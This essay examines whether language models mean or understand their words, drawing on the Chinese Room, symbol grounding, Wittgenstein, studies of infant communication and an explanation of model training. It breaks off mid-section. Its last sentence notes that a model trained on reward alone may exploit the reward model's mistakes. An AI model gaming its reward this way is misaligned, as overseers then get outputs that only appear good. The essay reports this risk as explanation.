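# Do language models understand or mean anything if their words serve no need of their own?

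## The argument from needs and what it claims

A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether such a system understands language or means anything by the sentences it produces. One argument that it does neither starts from what words do for the people who use them. People ask, refuse, warn and bargain with words, and they are often better or worse off depending on whether the words worked. A language model's output can leave its user better or worse off, but it is much less clear that it can do the same for the model.

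According to the argument from needs, a toddler who says "milk" means something by it, and a language model that prints "milk" does not, because the word serves no need of the model's. The toddler wants a drink, and if her father hands her water, she will probably say "milk" again. When someone making pancakes types "flour, eggs, salt" into a chatbot and asks what is missing, the model correctly answers "milk", but it doesn't drink milk, and nothing goes wrong for it if the cook ignores the answer.

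### Four questions about one word

The question "Does the model's 'milk' mean anything?" combines four questions: whether the printed word has a meaning, whether the model means something by it, whether any states inside the model represent milk, and whether the model understands the word. These questions can have different answers, and people can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

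Linguistic meaning is what a word conventionally means in a language community, whoever produces it, and a speaker can produce a meaningful word without understanding it. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green imagines uttering the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" (the dog barks) while knowing only that the first word is a noun and the second a verb. If the dog is barking, Green has said something true without knowing what. Green borrows J. L. Austin's term and calls this a phatic act, which is uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. It is a locutionary act if the speaker knows what the words mean, and an illocutionary act if the speaker commits to them, as in an assertion. If dust happened to settle on a countertop in the shape of the same sentence, there would be no words there, because nothing in how the shape came about was sensitive to grammar.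 Green thinks language models meet the low standard for phatic acts because their output follows grammatical structure in sophisticated ways, so their words carry their usual meanings.

By contrast, *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, a paper from September 2025, rests on the premise that speakers' intentions are necessary to fix what an expression means on a given occasion, partly because one form of words can express different concepts. "Milk", for example, can be a noun in a recipe and a verb in a dairy, and something has to determine which is meant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* (2015) distinguishes word types from word tokens. Here the type is the entry in the English lexicon, and the token is the particular string on a cook's screen. The type plainly has a meaning, and the dispute is over what it takes for the token to inherit it. Green's Swahili case suggests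 that it takes rather little, though ambiguous words may take more.

Speaker meaning is what a speaker intends to get across. When Green's neighbour admires "that deerhound" but the dog in the next yard is a wolfhound, she is referring to the wolfhound, even though the word she uses refers to deerhounds. A toddler who says "milk" while reaching for the yoghurt does much the same. Asking whether the model means something by "milk" in this sense is asking whether it intends to convey anything to the cook.

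Mental content is what an inner state represents, and hence what would make that state accurate or inaccurate. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that theories of representation have converged on requiring that the state carry information about the thing and that the system use that information in what it does next. Researchers can test for both conditions. For example, they train a simple classifier to read from a model's internal activity whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, then erase that information and see whether the model's verbs stop agreeing. Such tests do not establish that the state could be *wrong* about anything. Millière and Buckner point out that this also requires an account of what the state is supposed to track. A state can have content in this sense without the model trying to tell anyone anything. Goldstein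 and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, likewise treat inner representations and dispositions to act as separate matters.

Understanding comes in degrees. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle says he understands stories in English, less well in French, still less in German, and not at all in Chinese. He adds that understanding something means having mental states about it and getting them right. A listener can understand a word without meaning anything by it, as the father in the kitchen understands "milk" before he speaks.

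Whether the system is conscious, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be that system, is a further question. Undirected anxiety is an experience, yet Searle does not count it as being about anything, so on his view there can be experience without aboutness. He did not always separate the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes a 2010 restatement in which the 1980 conclusion covers consciousness as well as "intentionality", the philosophers' word for aboutness. One can assess the argument from needs without settling anything about experience, unless needs are defined as involving experience.

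### The premises

With the questions apart, the argument is short.

1. A speaker means something by a word only if the word serves that speaker's own needs.
2. A language model's words do not serve any needs of the model's own.
3. So a language model means nothing by its words.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, but it concerns speaker meaning, not what the words themselves mean. Green thinks critics of language models have confused the two before. In the 2021 article that likened the models to parrots, Emily Bender and colleagues observed that a model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, and on Green's reading they inferred from this that the text has no meaning. The argument from needs would require another premise to show that the model understands nothing, perhaps that nothing understands a word unless it could also mean something by it, and yet another to show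 that the model's inner states represent nothing.

Premise 1 is hard to believe if read strictly. A system needs whatever it must get or keep to go on existing or functioning. The toddler needs food, but she may also ask for milk in the blue cup, which she only wants. Most adult talk about football or the neighbours helps no one get or keep anything they need. A defender could count wants as well as needs, or require only that a speaker's language as a whole serve her needs, even if some individual words do not. Either revision changes what one has to show about the model.

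The word "own" matters just as much, because the model's "milk" does serve somebody, namely the cook. Philosophers distinguish original intentionality, where a thing is about something in its own right, from derived intentionality, where it is about something because others use or interpret it. *Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland 1987) treats an encyclopedia as a clear case of the derived kind, then considers loading it into a computer that answers typed questions. On the view it describes, this changes little, because the system is still a tool for our goals and has none of its own beyond the "artificial and derived" one of answering correctly. That view is very close to premise 2.

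Dennett and Haugeland call this a persuasive theme that is "not really an argument", and they have a point. A thing built for people's purposes may still have purposes, and its states may be about something even if nobody interprets them that way. To rule this out, the argument needs Premise 1 or something like it. They also think the most promising approach is to deny that even human mental states have a specially original aboutness. If they are right, "own" in the premises cannot mean "original", and the argument needs another way to say what the child has and the model lacks.

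### Three things "serves" can mean

A word can serve its speaker in three ways. She may have learned it because it worked for her (learning history), she may say it now to get an effect she wants (present motive), or the states in her that produce it may persist because of their effects (selected function). The toddler's "milk", a request that has worked before, plausibly serves her in all three ways at once. This makes the example persuasive, but it is a poor test because we cannot tell from it which of the three matters.

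On the learning-history reading, words learned from a dictionary are a problem for premise 1. Someone who looks up "crepuscular" in the afternoon and uses it correctly at dinner means something by it, though the word has never yet done anything for her. A defender could reply that her other words have, and that the new word gets its meaning from them. That may be so, but the defender then has to explain why a model's words cannot get their meaning from the millions of people whose words did work for them. Premise 2 is also open to question. Pre-training consists of predicting existing text, but developers then train the model further on human preferences or on success at tasks. In a sense the model goes on to produce the words that worked, though it is disputed whether they worked *for the model*.

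Reading "needs" as present motives is what makes the argument intuitive, but this reading faces a different set of counterexamples. Suppose a witness under oath gives evidence that will ruin her. She means every word, though her words serve no need of hers. One can answer that she wants to tell the truth or keep her oath. But if any aim counts as a need, "serves her needs" means little more than "she says it on purpose", and premise 1 is close to a definition of speaker meaning. The argument then no longer depends on needs and becomes an argument from missing intentions, like the one in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*. The fact that a model never gets thirsty would not settle whether it has aims.

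Something can have a selected function without wanting anything. Teleosemantic theories use this notion of function, holding that a state represents what evolution or learning selected it to track or to guide behaviour towards. Here the hard cases for premise 1 are words with no past, such as a nickname coined on the spot, and habits of speech that persist despite their effects. A man whose sarcasm keeps losing him jobs still means something by his remarks. A defender of the premise can reply that the function belongs to the general capacity for speech, which again moves the argument away from particular words.

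Having a function is also different from having a need. Dennett and Haugeland describe a soft-drink machine that goes into a certain state when someone inserts a US quarter. If the machine is moved to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, thickness, diameter and composition, that state now counts as accepting a quarter-balboa, and a US quarter counts as a slug, though nothing inside the machine has changed. The state can be in error, but the standard of error comes from the machine's owners. Selection can also serve someone else's benefit, as when breeders select cows for the milk they yield to farmers. So even if training gives a model's states functions, it doesn't follow that those functions serve the model.

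The argument fails if a critic defends premise 1 with a fact about present motives and premise 2 with a fact about learning history. For example, the critic might point to the toddler's thirst for premise 1, and for premise 2 to the model having learned "milk" by predicting text. These two facts don't establish the conclusion, because a speaker could want something now and ask for it with a word it had learned by prediction.

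### Searle, Harnad and Wittgenstein

The best-known precursor of the argument is Searle's Chinese Room. Searle's target was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying, the program could answer that the man did not eat it. Searle imagines sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and English rules for matching symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in stories and questions, and he passes back the symbols the rules dictate. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it understands no Chinese either. He concludes that whatever aboutness computers seem to have is in the minds of the people who program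 and use them.

Searle's argument does not depend on needs, since the man in the room already has plenty. If his keepers fed him only when his answers were good, the Chinese symbols would serve his need for food, but on Searle's view he still would not understand the stories. (He might come to mean *something* by the squiggle that brings lunch, but not what it means in Chinese.) Searle also considers a robot with a camera and limbs that does something very much like perceiving, walking, eating and drinking. He argues that if the man were inside it, shuffling symbols, the robot would understand no more than before. Searle thinks the program lacks the causal powers of the brain. He regards intentionality as a biological phenomenon like lactation, and nobody expects a computer simulation of lactation to produce milk. On this view, making a program hungry would not give it those powers, though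 Martians, or an artefact made of the right stuff, might have them.

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) recast Searle's complaint as an engineering question: how could symbols have a meaning that is intrinsic to the system, instead of "parasitic on the meanings in our heads"? Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary would only be led from one entry to another, without learning what any of the words meant. Harnad's solution is to ground symbols in perception. A system needs analogue copies of the shapes that horses cast on its sensors to tell one horse from another. To recognise something as a horse, it also needs detectors, mostly learned, for the features that separate horses from mules and donkeys. "Horse" then names whatever the detector picks out, and more complex descriptions build on such names. By that standard, a device that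 reliably sorted milk from other white liquids and labelled it would have gone a long way towards grounding "milk", even if it never felt thirst.

Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem for systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and did not count neural networks among them. Millière and Buckner hold that a model that learns only from text still faces a version of the problem, and Bender and Alexander Koller raise the same worry with a thought experiment about an octopus. The worry is about contact with the world, but a system could have that contact without having a stake in anything it detects.

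The toddler example has a predecessor in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), which opens with Augustine's recollection of learning to talk. Augustine watched his elders name things, worked out what the sounds stood for, and then used them "to express my own desires". Wittgenstein thinks this picture fits only a small part of language, and he describes a simple language that it does fit. A builder calls out "block", "pillar", "slab" or "beam", and an assistant brings the stone. Wittgenstein calls the words, together with the actions that go with them, a "language-game". He says that for a large class of cases, "though not for all", the meaning of a word is its use in the language.

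Wittgenstein resists the easy step from use to usefulness. His list of language-games in the *Investigations* includes telling jokes, guessing riddles, singing catches and play-acting. He also denies that a sentence gets its sense from its effect. "Bring me milk" makes sense, but "Milk me sugar" does not. Even if someone says "Milk me sugar" precisely to make another person stare and gape, and it works, the sentence is not an order to stare and gape. So the toddler's success in getting milk cannot by itself be what makes her word mean milk.

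Needing and understanding are also separate in the builders example. The builder needs the slab, and the assistant understands the call by acting on it in the right way. In the pancake exchange, the model is roughly in the assistant's position, responding to somebody else's need. It is unclear how far the comparison holds, since the assistant is a person with a life beyond the building site, and Wittgenstein ties language to a "form of life" rather than to single exchanges. But the model's lack of needs does not settle whether it takes a real part in the activity, so a critic who relies on Wittgenstein has to argue separately that it does not.

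A closer relative of the argument from needs is John Haugeland's complaint that computers "don't give a damn", which *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* traces to a 1979 essay. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) applies the idea to language models, treating care and the capacity to take responsibility as the conditions that make understanding possible. This is similar to the argument from needs, but caring and needing are different things. A houseplant needs water without caring about anything, and a retired chess player may care a great deal about an endgame she doesn't need.

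## How children's words come to do things for them

When a newborn cries, her father picks her up and feeds her. Her crying does something for her, although she does not cry in order to fetch him and means nothing by it. Eighteen months later she says "milk" to him, and she clearly means something. This later stage gives the argument from needs its most persuasive example. How the child gets from crying to speaking bears on premise 1, the claim that a speaker means something by a word only if the word serves her own needs.

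### From cries to words

The usual account goes back to Bates, Camaioni and Volterra, who applied J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts to babies in *The acquisition of performatives prior to speech* (1975). Austin's theory includes the locutionary and illocutionary acts that Green uses, and also a perlocutionary act, which is the effect an utterance has on whoever hears it. In *Communicative act development*, Casillas and Hilbrink give the example of a parent who says "here comes the choo-choo!" while feeding a child. The words describe a train, the parent means that the child should open her mouth, and the effect, if the utterance succeeds, is that she eats.

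Bates and colleagues proposed that infants first affect other people, then do so intentionally, and only later use words, whereas adults usually do all three at once. Dimitrova (2020) summarises this sequence in *The Role of Common Ground on Object Use*. In their first months infants cry, smile, gaze and make noises, and adults respond whether or not the infants are trying to tell them anything. Parents also talk as though the infants are trying to communicate. When a six-month-old shrieks, a parent may answer, "You are not happy, are you?" Infants begin to use signals on purpose at around ten months, and words that refer to things by about twelve months.

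Psychologists judge whether an infant is gesturing on purpose mainly by where she looks. A baby who strains towards a toy may just be trying to reach it. If she stretches out her arm and looks back and forth between the toy and her father's face, she seems to expect something of him. Bates and colleagues described two such gestures. An infant makes a request, which they called a protoimperative, when she uses an adult to get an object. She makes a protodeclarative when she shows an adult an object to get his attention, for instance by holding up a shoe.

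Children then start using words for what they already did with gestures. A toddler who says "milk" probably reached for the cup and looked at her father some months earlier, and he probably handed it to her. Dimitrova thinks infants learn that looks and noises can get a response largely because parents respond to them before the infants intend anything. If so, the learning-history reading of "serves" fits these first signals well, since the child keeps using them because they worked.

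The newborn's cry is still awkward for the argument. It clearly serves a need of her own, and evolution presumably shaped it to do so, yet on this account she means nothing by it. That doesn't refute premise 1, which says only that serving a need is necessary for meaning something. But her cries served her needs for ten months before she meant anything, and she began to mean something when she began intending to affect somebody. A defender of the argument has to explain why meaning requires a need as well as that intention.

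### Halliday's son and the word "Mummy"

The linguist Michael Halliday followed his son Nigel through the same months. His *Towards a Language-Based Theory of Learning* (1993) describes signs that infants invent before they know any words of their parents' language. In examples from his own data, grasping an object and letting it go meant "I want that". Touching it lightly and briefly meant "I don't want that", and a longer, firmer touch meant that the adult should keep doing what he was doing with it, such as throwing it in the air.

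Halliday calls the system that grows out of such signs a protolanguage, dates it to roughly eight to sixteen months, and sorts the signs by what they do for the child. She uses instrumental and regulatory signs to get things and services ("give me that!", "sing to me!"), interactional signs to create closeness ("let's be together"), and personal signs to express her own state, such as liking something or being curious about it. She may also have a sign for pretending, often accompanied by laughter. So even before she produces anything an outsider would recognise as talk, she uses many of her signs to get nothing beyond the exchange itself.

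A child uses a protolanguage sign to get something done, but Halliday does not think the sign names anything. His example is "mamamama", which may begin as "I want that", turn into "I want Mummy to give me that" and then into "I want Mummy!", and only later become "Mummy", the name of a person. Halliday could date this change in Nigel, who at fifteen months was using "Mummy", "Daddy" and "Anna" for things like "play with me" and "I'm giving this to you". Then, within three days, Nigel began to say each name to two different tunes, one for "where are you?" and one for "there you are!" He could now change the name and the tune independently, and Halliday thinks this is what made the sounds into names. At a later stage, a child does the same with "mummy book", using one tune to ask for the book and another to remark that it is Mummy's.

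If Halliday is right, a word comes to refer to something when it is no longer tied to any one use. A toddler who could only use "milk" to ask for milk would have something more like an early sign than a word. Her "milk" means milk partly because she can also say it when the cat is drinking some or when the carton is empty. The toddler example seems at first to suggest nearly the opposite, that the word gets its meaning from its close connection to her thirst.

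The evidence comes from one boy, whose father translated his sounds, and a more skeptical listener might find less meaning in "mamamama". Halliday also thinks that words always keep doing things. His principle for the mature language is "that meaning is at once both doing and understanding", so that every clause both represents some experience and sets up some relation to the listener. A defender of the argument from needs could accept all of this and say that a word must first have done something for the child before it can be used apart from the child's needs.

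### Routines and replies

Jerome Bruner, a psychologist who filmed mothers and infants at play, was interested in the settings in which children first use words to get things done. In *Child's talk* (1983), he doubted that infants learn grammar for its own sake and wrote that its mastery seems always "to be instrumental to doing something". The settings he had in mind were "formats", small routines such as peekaboo that mother and child repeat until both know exactly what comes next. A child who knows the game can tell what a sound is for by when it comes, before she understands the sound itself.

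Looking at picture books was another of these routines. The mother says "Look!", asks "What's that?", names the picture and approves of her son's reply. At first she accepts any babble. Once he can make a word-like sound, she insists on one, and later she insists on the right word. Bruner named the adult's side the Language Acquisition Support System, in answer to Noam Chomsky's inborn Language Acquisition Device. Tomasello (2007) describes formats as a scaffolding in which the infant's attempts to communicate took place inside an exchange that already meant something to both parties.

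Bruner's term "instrumental" covers much more than meeting a need. A child playing peekaboo isn't lacking anything, but when she learns to say "boo" on cue, she gets another round of a game she likes. The boy with the picture book gets his mother's approval and a turn to speak.

If infants communicate because it works, infants whose parents answer them more should communicate more. Laboratory studies of babbling provide evidence for this. Salter, Bannard and colleagues (2025), in *Learning mechanisms influencing infants' early socio-pragmatic abilities*, summarise experiments by Michael Goldstein and others in which nine-month-olds adjusted their sounds as their carers responded. Five-month-olds already expected an answer when they babbled, even from a stranger.

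In *Adult responses to infant prelinguistic vocalizations are associated with infant vocabulary*, Lopez, Walle and colleagues (2020) recorded 53 infants, aged about thirteen months, at home for a day using recorders in their vests, and coded half an hour of each recording by hand. An adult who hears "ba" may imitate it, turn it into the nearest real word ("ball"), or expand on it ("yes, that is a big red ball"). Infants who both produced more speech-like syllables and got more of these replies could say more words, according to their parents. Lopez and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which adults reply more to speech-like sounds and infants make more such sounds after a reply. Their own data are correlations, though, and babies who are about to talk may prompt adults to reply in these ways.

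Salter and colleagues ran a randomised trial, which can in principle show which way the influence runs. When their infants were about six months old, parents in the United Kingdom began getting text messages with links to short videos. Some were sent videos on responding to babies, for example by talking about whatever had caught the baby's interest, and the others were sent videos on topics like diet and dental care. When the infants were twelve months old, 125 families sent in five minutes of usable film. Parents who had been sent the videos on responding gave about 40% more replies relevant to what the infant was communicating about. Their infants also pointed, vocalised at them, and showed and gave them things more often, but that difference just missed significance in the main planned comparison (p = 0.054, one-tailed). It reached significance in a second planned analysis that took the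 parents' education into account. Salter and colleagues conclude that the effect is causal. They may well be right, but these results are weak evidence for it, and parents had opened only about a third of the links.

In none of these studies did anyone hand the infant food for saying "ba". What followed the sound was a reply, and if the feedback loop exists, a reply is enough to keep it going. (Some researchers now train small language models on feedback modelled on a caregiver's replies.)

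### How much of it is asking?

The toddler in the kitchen is making a request. *Growing Communicators* (Karadağ, Westermann and Bazhydai, 2026) provides evidence on whether requests are the normal case, with other uses added later. The researchers took an hour of home video for each of 47 toddlers in New York, aged 13, 18 or 23 months, and noted every time a child pointed, reached, gave something or held something out to another person. The children started 2,817 such exchanges, and the researchers judged what each one was for.

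| What the toddler was doing | Share of exchanges she started |
|---|---|
| Expressing: sharing a feeling or interest, or getting and keeping attention | 49.9% |
| Requesting an object or an action | 40.0% |
| Seeking information or help | 8.3% |
| Giving information | 1.7% |

The first figure is uncertain because Karadağ and colleagues counted an exchange as expressive whenever the context did not clearly support another reading, and they required extra evidence, such as persistence, before calling anything a request. The true share of requests could therefore be higher. They also coded only gestures, so the table does not directly count what toddlers' *words* were for. The last row leaves out answers to parents' questions. With those included, 40 of the 47 children gave somebody information at least once in the hour, for instance by answering a parent who really did not know where something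 was.

It is unclear whether children start by making requests and only later communicate for other reasons. Requests made up 47% of the exchanges at 13 months and 35% at 23 months, as we would expect if they do, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. With 47 children, they could have detected only a large effect. Studies also disagree about whether requesting appears before showing. Karadağ and colleagues cite one laboratory study in which requesting came first, at eleven months, and others in which infants did both at nine months.

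Even on the most cautious reading of these numbers, much of what toddlers try to communicate is not a request. One could still suspect that the showing and pointing are disguised requests, perhaps for attention or a cuddle. The psychologist Chris Moore and colleagues made a similar argument. They proposed that a twelve-month-old who points at a dog wants the adult to react warmly to *her*, and is using the dog to get that reaction.

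Liszkowski, Carpenter and colleagues (2004) tested this suggestion in *Twelve-month-olds point to share attention and interest*. Seventy-five German infants sat facing a large screen with curtained windows, in which puppets, stuffed animals or coloured lights appeared well out of reach. Whenever an infant pointed, a woman sitting beside the infant reacted for ten seconds. Each infant always got the same one of four reactions. In the first group, the woman looked back and forth between the puppet and the infant and talked happily about what they were both seeing. In the second, she ignored the puppet and talked just as happily to the infant about the infant ("Did you sleep well?"). In the third, she looked at the puppet in silence, and in the fourth, she picked at her nails.

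Liszkowski and colleagues conclude that infants want the adult to attend to the thing they point at and to respond to them about it. Infants whose partner shared their interest pointed on more of the ten trials than infants in any other group. The others pointed more often within a trial, as if trying again. Neither the happy talk about how they had slept nor the silent look seems to have satisfied them, which suggests they wanted more than a warm reaction to themselves or a look from the adult. However, the researchers had not settled in advance exactly what a satisfied infant would do, and they read both more pointing across trials and less pointing within them as signs of satisfaction. They also dropped 26 infants who never pointed during the session. Still, neither of the simpler motives explains the pattern well.

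The wish to share is also distinct from the wish to get things. Liszkowski and colleagues note that young children with autism, like apes raised by people, typically point to request things but not to share interest in them. This is evidence against treating showing as an indirect way of asking, but it gives no reason to think that requests mean less than showing does.

### When the adult gets it wrong

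Children's requests might still be only about getting the object. When a child says "milk" to her father, gets juice and says "milk!" again, she is repairing her message, or trying to correct a misunderstanding, but she also still wants milk. We can't tell from ordinary repairs whether she cares that her father understood her, because a child who is misunderstood nearly always also fails to get what she asked for.

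Shwe and Markman (1997), in *Young Children's Appreciation of the Mental Impact of Their Communicative Signals*, tried to separate children's wish to be understood from their wish to get what they ask for. They had an adult either understand or misunderstand a request from a child of thirty months, and varied independently whether the child got the toy. The children did more to clarify what they wanted after a misunderstanding, even when they got the right toy. The design leaves open whether they cared about being understood, though, because a child who hears an adult name the wrong toy before handing over the right one may speak up only to avoid getting the wrong one.

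Grosse, Behne and colleagues (2010), in *Infants Communicate in Order to Be Understood*, studied repairs from children who already had the object, so they could not have been trying to get it. They also tested much younger children, 60 in all, aged 18, 24 and 30 months. The five conditions differed in whether the adult understood the request, what she got wrong if she didn't, and whether the child received the requested object.

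In the most telling condition, the adult misunderstood the child but handed over the right object by accident. For example, a toddler might say "milk" and her father might reply "Juice? Here's your juice", then absent-mindedly hand her the milk. If she wanted only the milk, she would have no reason to say more. Yet more of the children repaired their message in this condition than when the adult understood them and handed over the object. In another condition, the adult understood but made the child wait. These children had good reason to ask again because they didn't have the object, but they repaired their message less than the children who had been given the object and misunderstood.

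Grosse and colleagues found that children also suited their repairs to the adult's mistake, repairing a request differently when the adult thought of the wrong object than when the adult took the request for a remark. This difference is hard to explain if a wrong reply simply unsettles a child and makes her repeat herself.

The result is weaker at the youngest age. Many of the 18-month-olds did not try to correct the adult in the "happy accident", where the adult misunderstood them but gave them what they wanted anyway. These children were slower to turn away from the adult than children who had been understood, which suggests that they noticed something was wrong. But a child may linger because the adult's odd behavior puzzles her, so it is generous to count this as wanting to be understood. The evidence is considerably stronger by 24 or 30 months.

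### A leaner reading

Tomasello describes a long-running debate over whether infants are trying to influence what other people think and intend, or only what they do. On the second view, a child can point or use a word to get people to do things without any understanding of their minds.

Someone who takes this view can suggest that the child in the happy accident may have learned to object to the wrong word as soon as she hears it, whatever is in her hand, because in most households an adult who says "juice" then brings juice. Or she may want the adult to say the right word because that is how the exchange normally goes, without thinking about what he believes. The philosopher Scarafone defends a more developed alternative, arguing that there is no convincing evidence that infants reason about minds in the way that standard theories of communication require. On Scarafone's view, infants communicate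 by taking on commitments and holding others to theirs. They can do this without knowing it, much as people can learn to play a game before they know its rules. One could then describe the child in the happy accident as objecting to a wrong move.

Which of these readings is right matters for speaker meaning. If meaning something requires intending to change what somebody thinks, then on the lean reading an 18-month-old does not yet mean anything by "milk", even when thirsty, and the argument from needs loses its main example. Most people would rather conclude that the requirement is too strong. But it would be inconsistent to relax it for toddlers and keep it in full for language models.

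Who is right matters much less for the question about *needs*. The happy accident is a problem only for the leanest position, on which the child wants only the object. Whether she wants her father to understand her, to say "milk", or to make the right move in a game, she wants something from him besides the milk, and she will go to some trouble for it after the milk has arrived.

### How wide "need" has to be

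Strictly speaking, a toddler needs milk but does not need a stranger to agree that a puppet is blue, or her father to say correctly what she just asked for. Yet if she ever means anything, she means something when she points at the puppet. So premise 1 is false of toddlers, the speakers it was modelled on, unless "need" also covers wanting to share attention with people and wanting them to understand.

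A defender may accept a wider sense of serving a need. Infants depend on adults for everything, and the urge to share attention plausibly evolved because it kept adults close and helped infants learn from them. Each act of pointing might then serve a need indirectly. But this defence relies on the history of the species, while the infant herself is interested only in the puppet. It uses the selected-function reading of "serves", and a critic who adopts that reading has to apply it to the model in premise 2 as well.

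The other way to widen the premise is to count the infant's wants directly, including the wish to share and to be understood. This fits the evidence better. The critic would then have to show that a language model has no such social aims, which is a claim about its motives. Its lack of a body that needs feeding would matter only if social aims depended on having such a body, and the studies of pointing and repair don't test whether they do.

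*Infants Produce Optimally Informative Points* (Tauzin, Call and Gergely, 2024) describes infants as pointing to give another person information that person needs. In the pancake exchange, the cook needed to know what was missing, and the model told him. If infants mean something when they help in this way, we can't conclude that the model meant nothing just because the need was the cook's. However, infants may also want to help, which may not be true of the model.

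### What infants learn by listening

Infants also learn a great deal about language just by hearing it, and some of what they learn is close to what a language model learns from text.

The classic demonstration is *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants* (1996), by Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport. Speech has no reliable gaps between words, so an infant has to work out that "prettybaby" is two words. One clue is how well each syllable predicts the next. The transitional probability from syllable X to syllable Y is the number of times Y follows X, divided by the number of times X occurs. It tends to be high within a word, because "ty" often follows "pre", and low across a word boundary, because many different syllables can follow "pretty".

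Saffran and colleagues built a stream of synthetic speech in which the only clue to word boundaries was how often one syllable followed another. The stream repeated four invented three-syllable words, such as "bidaku" and "golabu", in random order and without pauses or stress. The probability of the next syllable was 1 within a word and about one third across a word boundary. Eight-month-olds heard the stream for two minutes. Afterwards they listened longer to sequences that straddled a word boundary than to the words themselves, which researchers take as a sign that the straddling sequences sounded new to them. The infants may not have calculated probabilities, since remembering recurring chunks would give much the same result. Either way, they learned where the words were from speech that had no meaning, did not respond to them and brought them no reward.

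They had learned the sounds of some words, but not any meanings. Learning the sounds seems to help infants learn meanings later. Katharine Graf Estes and colleagues reported in 2007 that 17-month-olds who had heard a similar stream could then learn one of its words as the name of an object, but failed to do so with syllable sequences that had not been words in the stream. Infants also start learning meanings well before they talk. Between six and nine months, they already know many common nouns and will look towards the right picture when a parent names a food or a part of the body.

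At nine months an infant can know what a word refers to without ever having said it, so saying it cannot have got her anything. This is a problem for anyone who bases premise 1 on how words are learned. Other people's use of the word may have served her, since she often hears "banana" when she is given one. But a critic cannot say that children learn words by using them while models learn words by predicting what comes next, because children do both, and they pick up patterns in speech for months before they say a word.

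There is also evidence that exposure alone does not always work. In 2003 Patricia Kuhl, Feng-Ming Tsao and Huei-Mei Liu published an experiment in which nine-month-old American infants spent twelve sessions with a Mandarin speaker who read to them and played with them. Afterwards the infants could tell apart two Mandarin speech sounds that a comparison group, who had heard only English, found hard to distinguish. Other infants got the same speakers and material on video or as sound alone, and learned nothing measurable. The experiment tested speech sounds, not words, and a live visitor may just have held the infants' attention better. Saffran's infants, after all, had learned from a loudspeaker. But the infants with the live visitor didn't need Mandarin either, since everyone else around them spoke English.

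## What a language model's words are selected for in training

Language models, like infants, learn words in more than one way, so whether a model learned its words because they worked depends on the stage of training and on whom the words worked for. Premise 2 claims that a model's words serve no needs of its own. A critic who supports this premise by pointing out that models predict text describes only one stage of training.

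### Pre-training

In pre-training, engineers run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine what it does, so that it gets better at predicting each next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the developers used more than 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents such as scientific papers. At every position in the text, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Training then tries to reduce a number called the loss:

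loss = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token that comes next in the text, and p is the probability the model gave it based on the tokens before it. Suppose the text is a pancake recipe and the next word is "milk". If the model gave "milk" a probability of 0.2, that word adds −log 0.2, or 1.61, to the loss (using natural logarithms). If an adjustment to the weights raises the probability to 0.5, the word adds only 0.69. The probabilities of other words matter only because they leave less for "milk". If "milk" has 0.2, the loss at this word is the same whether the model puts the remaining 0.8 on "water" or on "bleach".

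The training text stays the same whatever the model predicts. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* explains that engineers ignore the model's guess once they have measured the loss, and give it the correct word before it predicts the next one, a method called teacher forcing. A toddler who says "juice" by mistake gets juice, but a model that expected "water" where the text has "milk" still goes on to predict what follows "milk". Strictly speaking, the model produces no words at this stage, because nobody picks one from its probabilities, and the only words involved are those of whoever wrote the recipe.

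Comparing the model's predictions with the text changes its later behaviour, since the loss determines how the software adjusts the weights. The standard is what the author wrote. If a pancake recipe has the misprint "mlik", training pushes the model towards "mlik". Whether the pancakes were any good makes no difference at this stage, although people tend to copy out recipes that worked for them.

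Gomes and Shyam (2024) argue in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots* that next-token prediction is a way of acquiring a language and implies nothing about how the language is then used. That seems right, so a critic can't infer from pre-training that a model will never do anything with the word "milk", just as we couldn't infer this about an infant who has so far only heard the word. A defender of the model also can't cite pre-training as a time when the model's words served its needs.

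A model that has only been pre-trained continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that was asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, but went on to name the governor of Florida and, a little later, to give a deadline under an internet gambling law. Developers deal with this by training the model on example conversations, using the same loss as before but counting only the tokens of the answers. These answers suit a chatbot better than web pages do, but they are still someone else's words, often another model's.

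### Preference training

In the standard form of preference training, the model writes answers and developers adjust it according to how much people would like them. People first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. They usually fit the scores so that the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted probability that people prefer A is about 73%.

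The language model then writes answers to a large number of prompts, and training adjusts its weights to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward for an answer y that the model being trained, π, gives to a prompt x. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, π_ref. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over π's answers of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under π to its probability under π_ref. The developer chooses β, the weight of the penalty. The penalty is included because the reward model makes mistakes, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a model trained on reward alone may exploit them.

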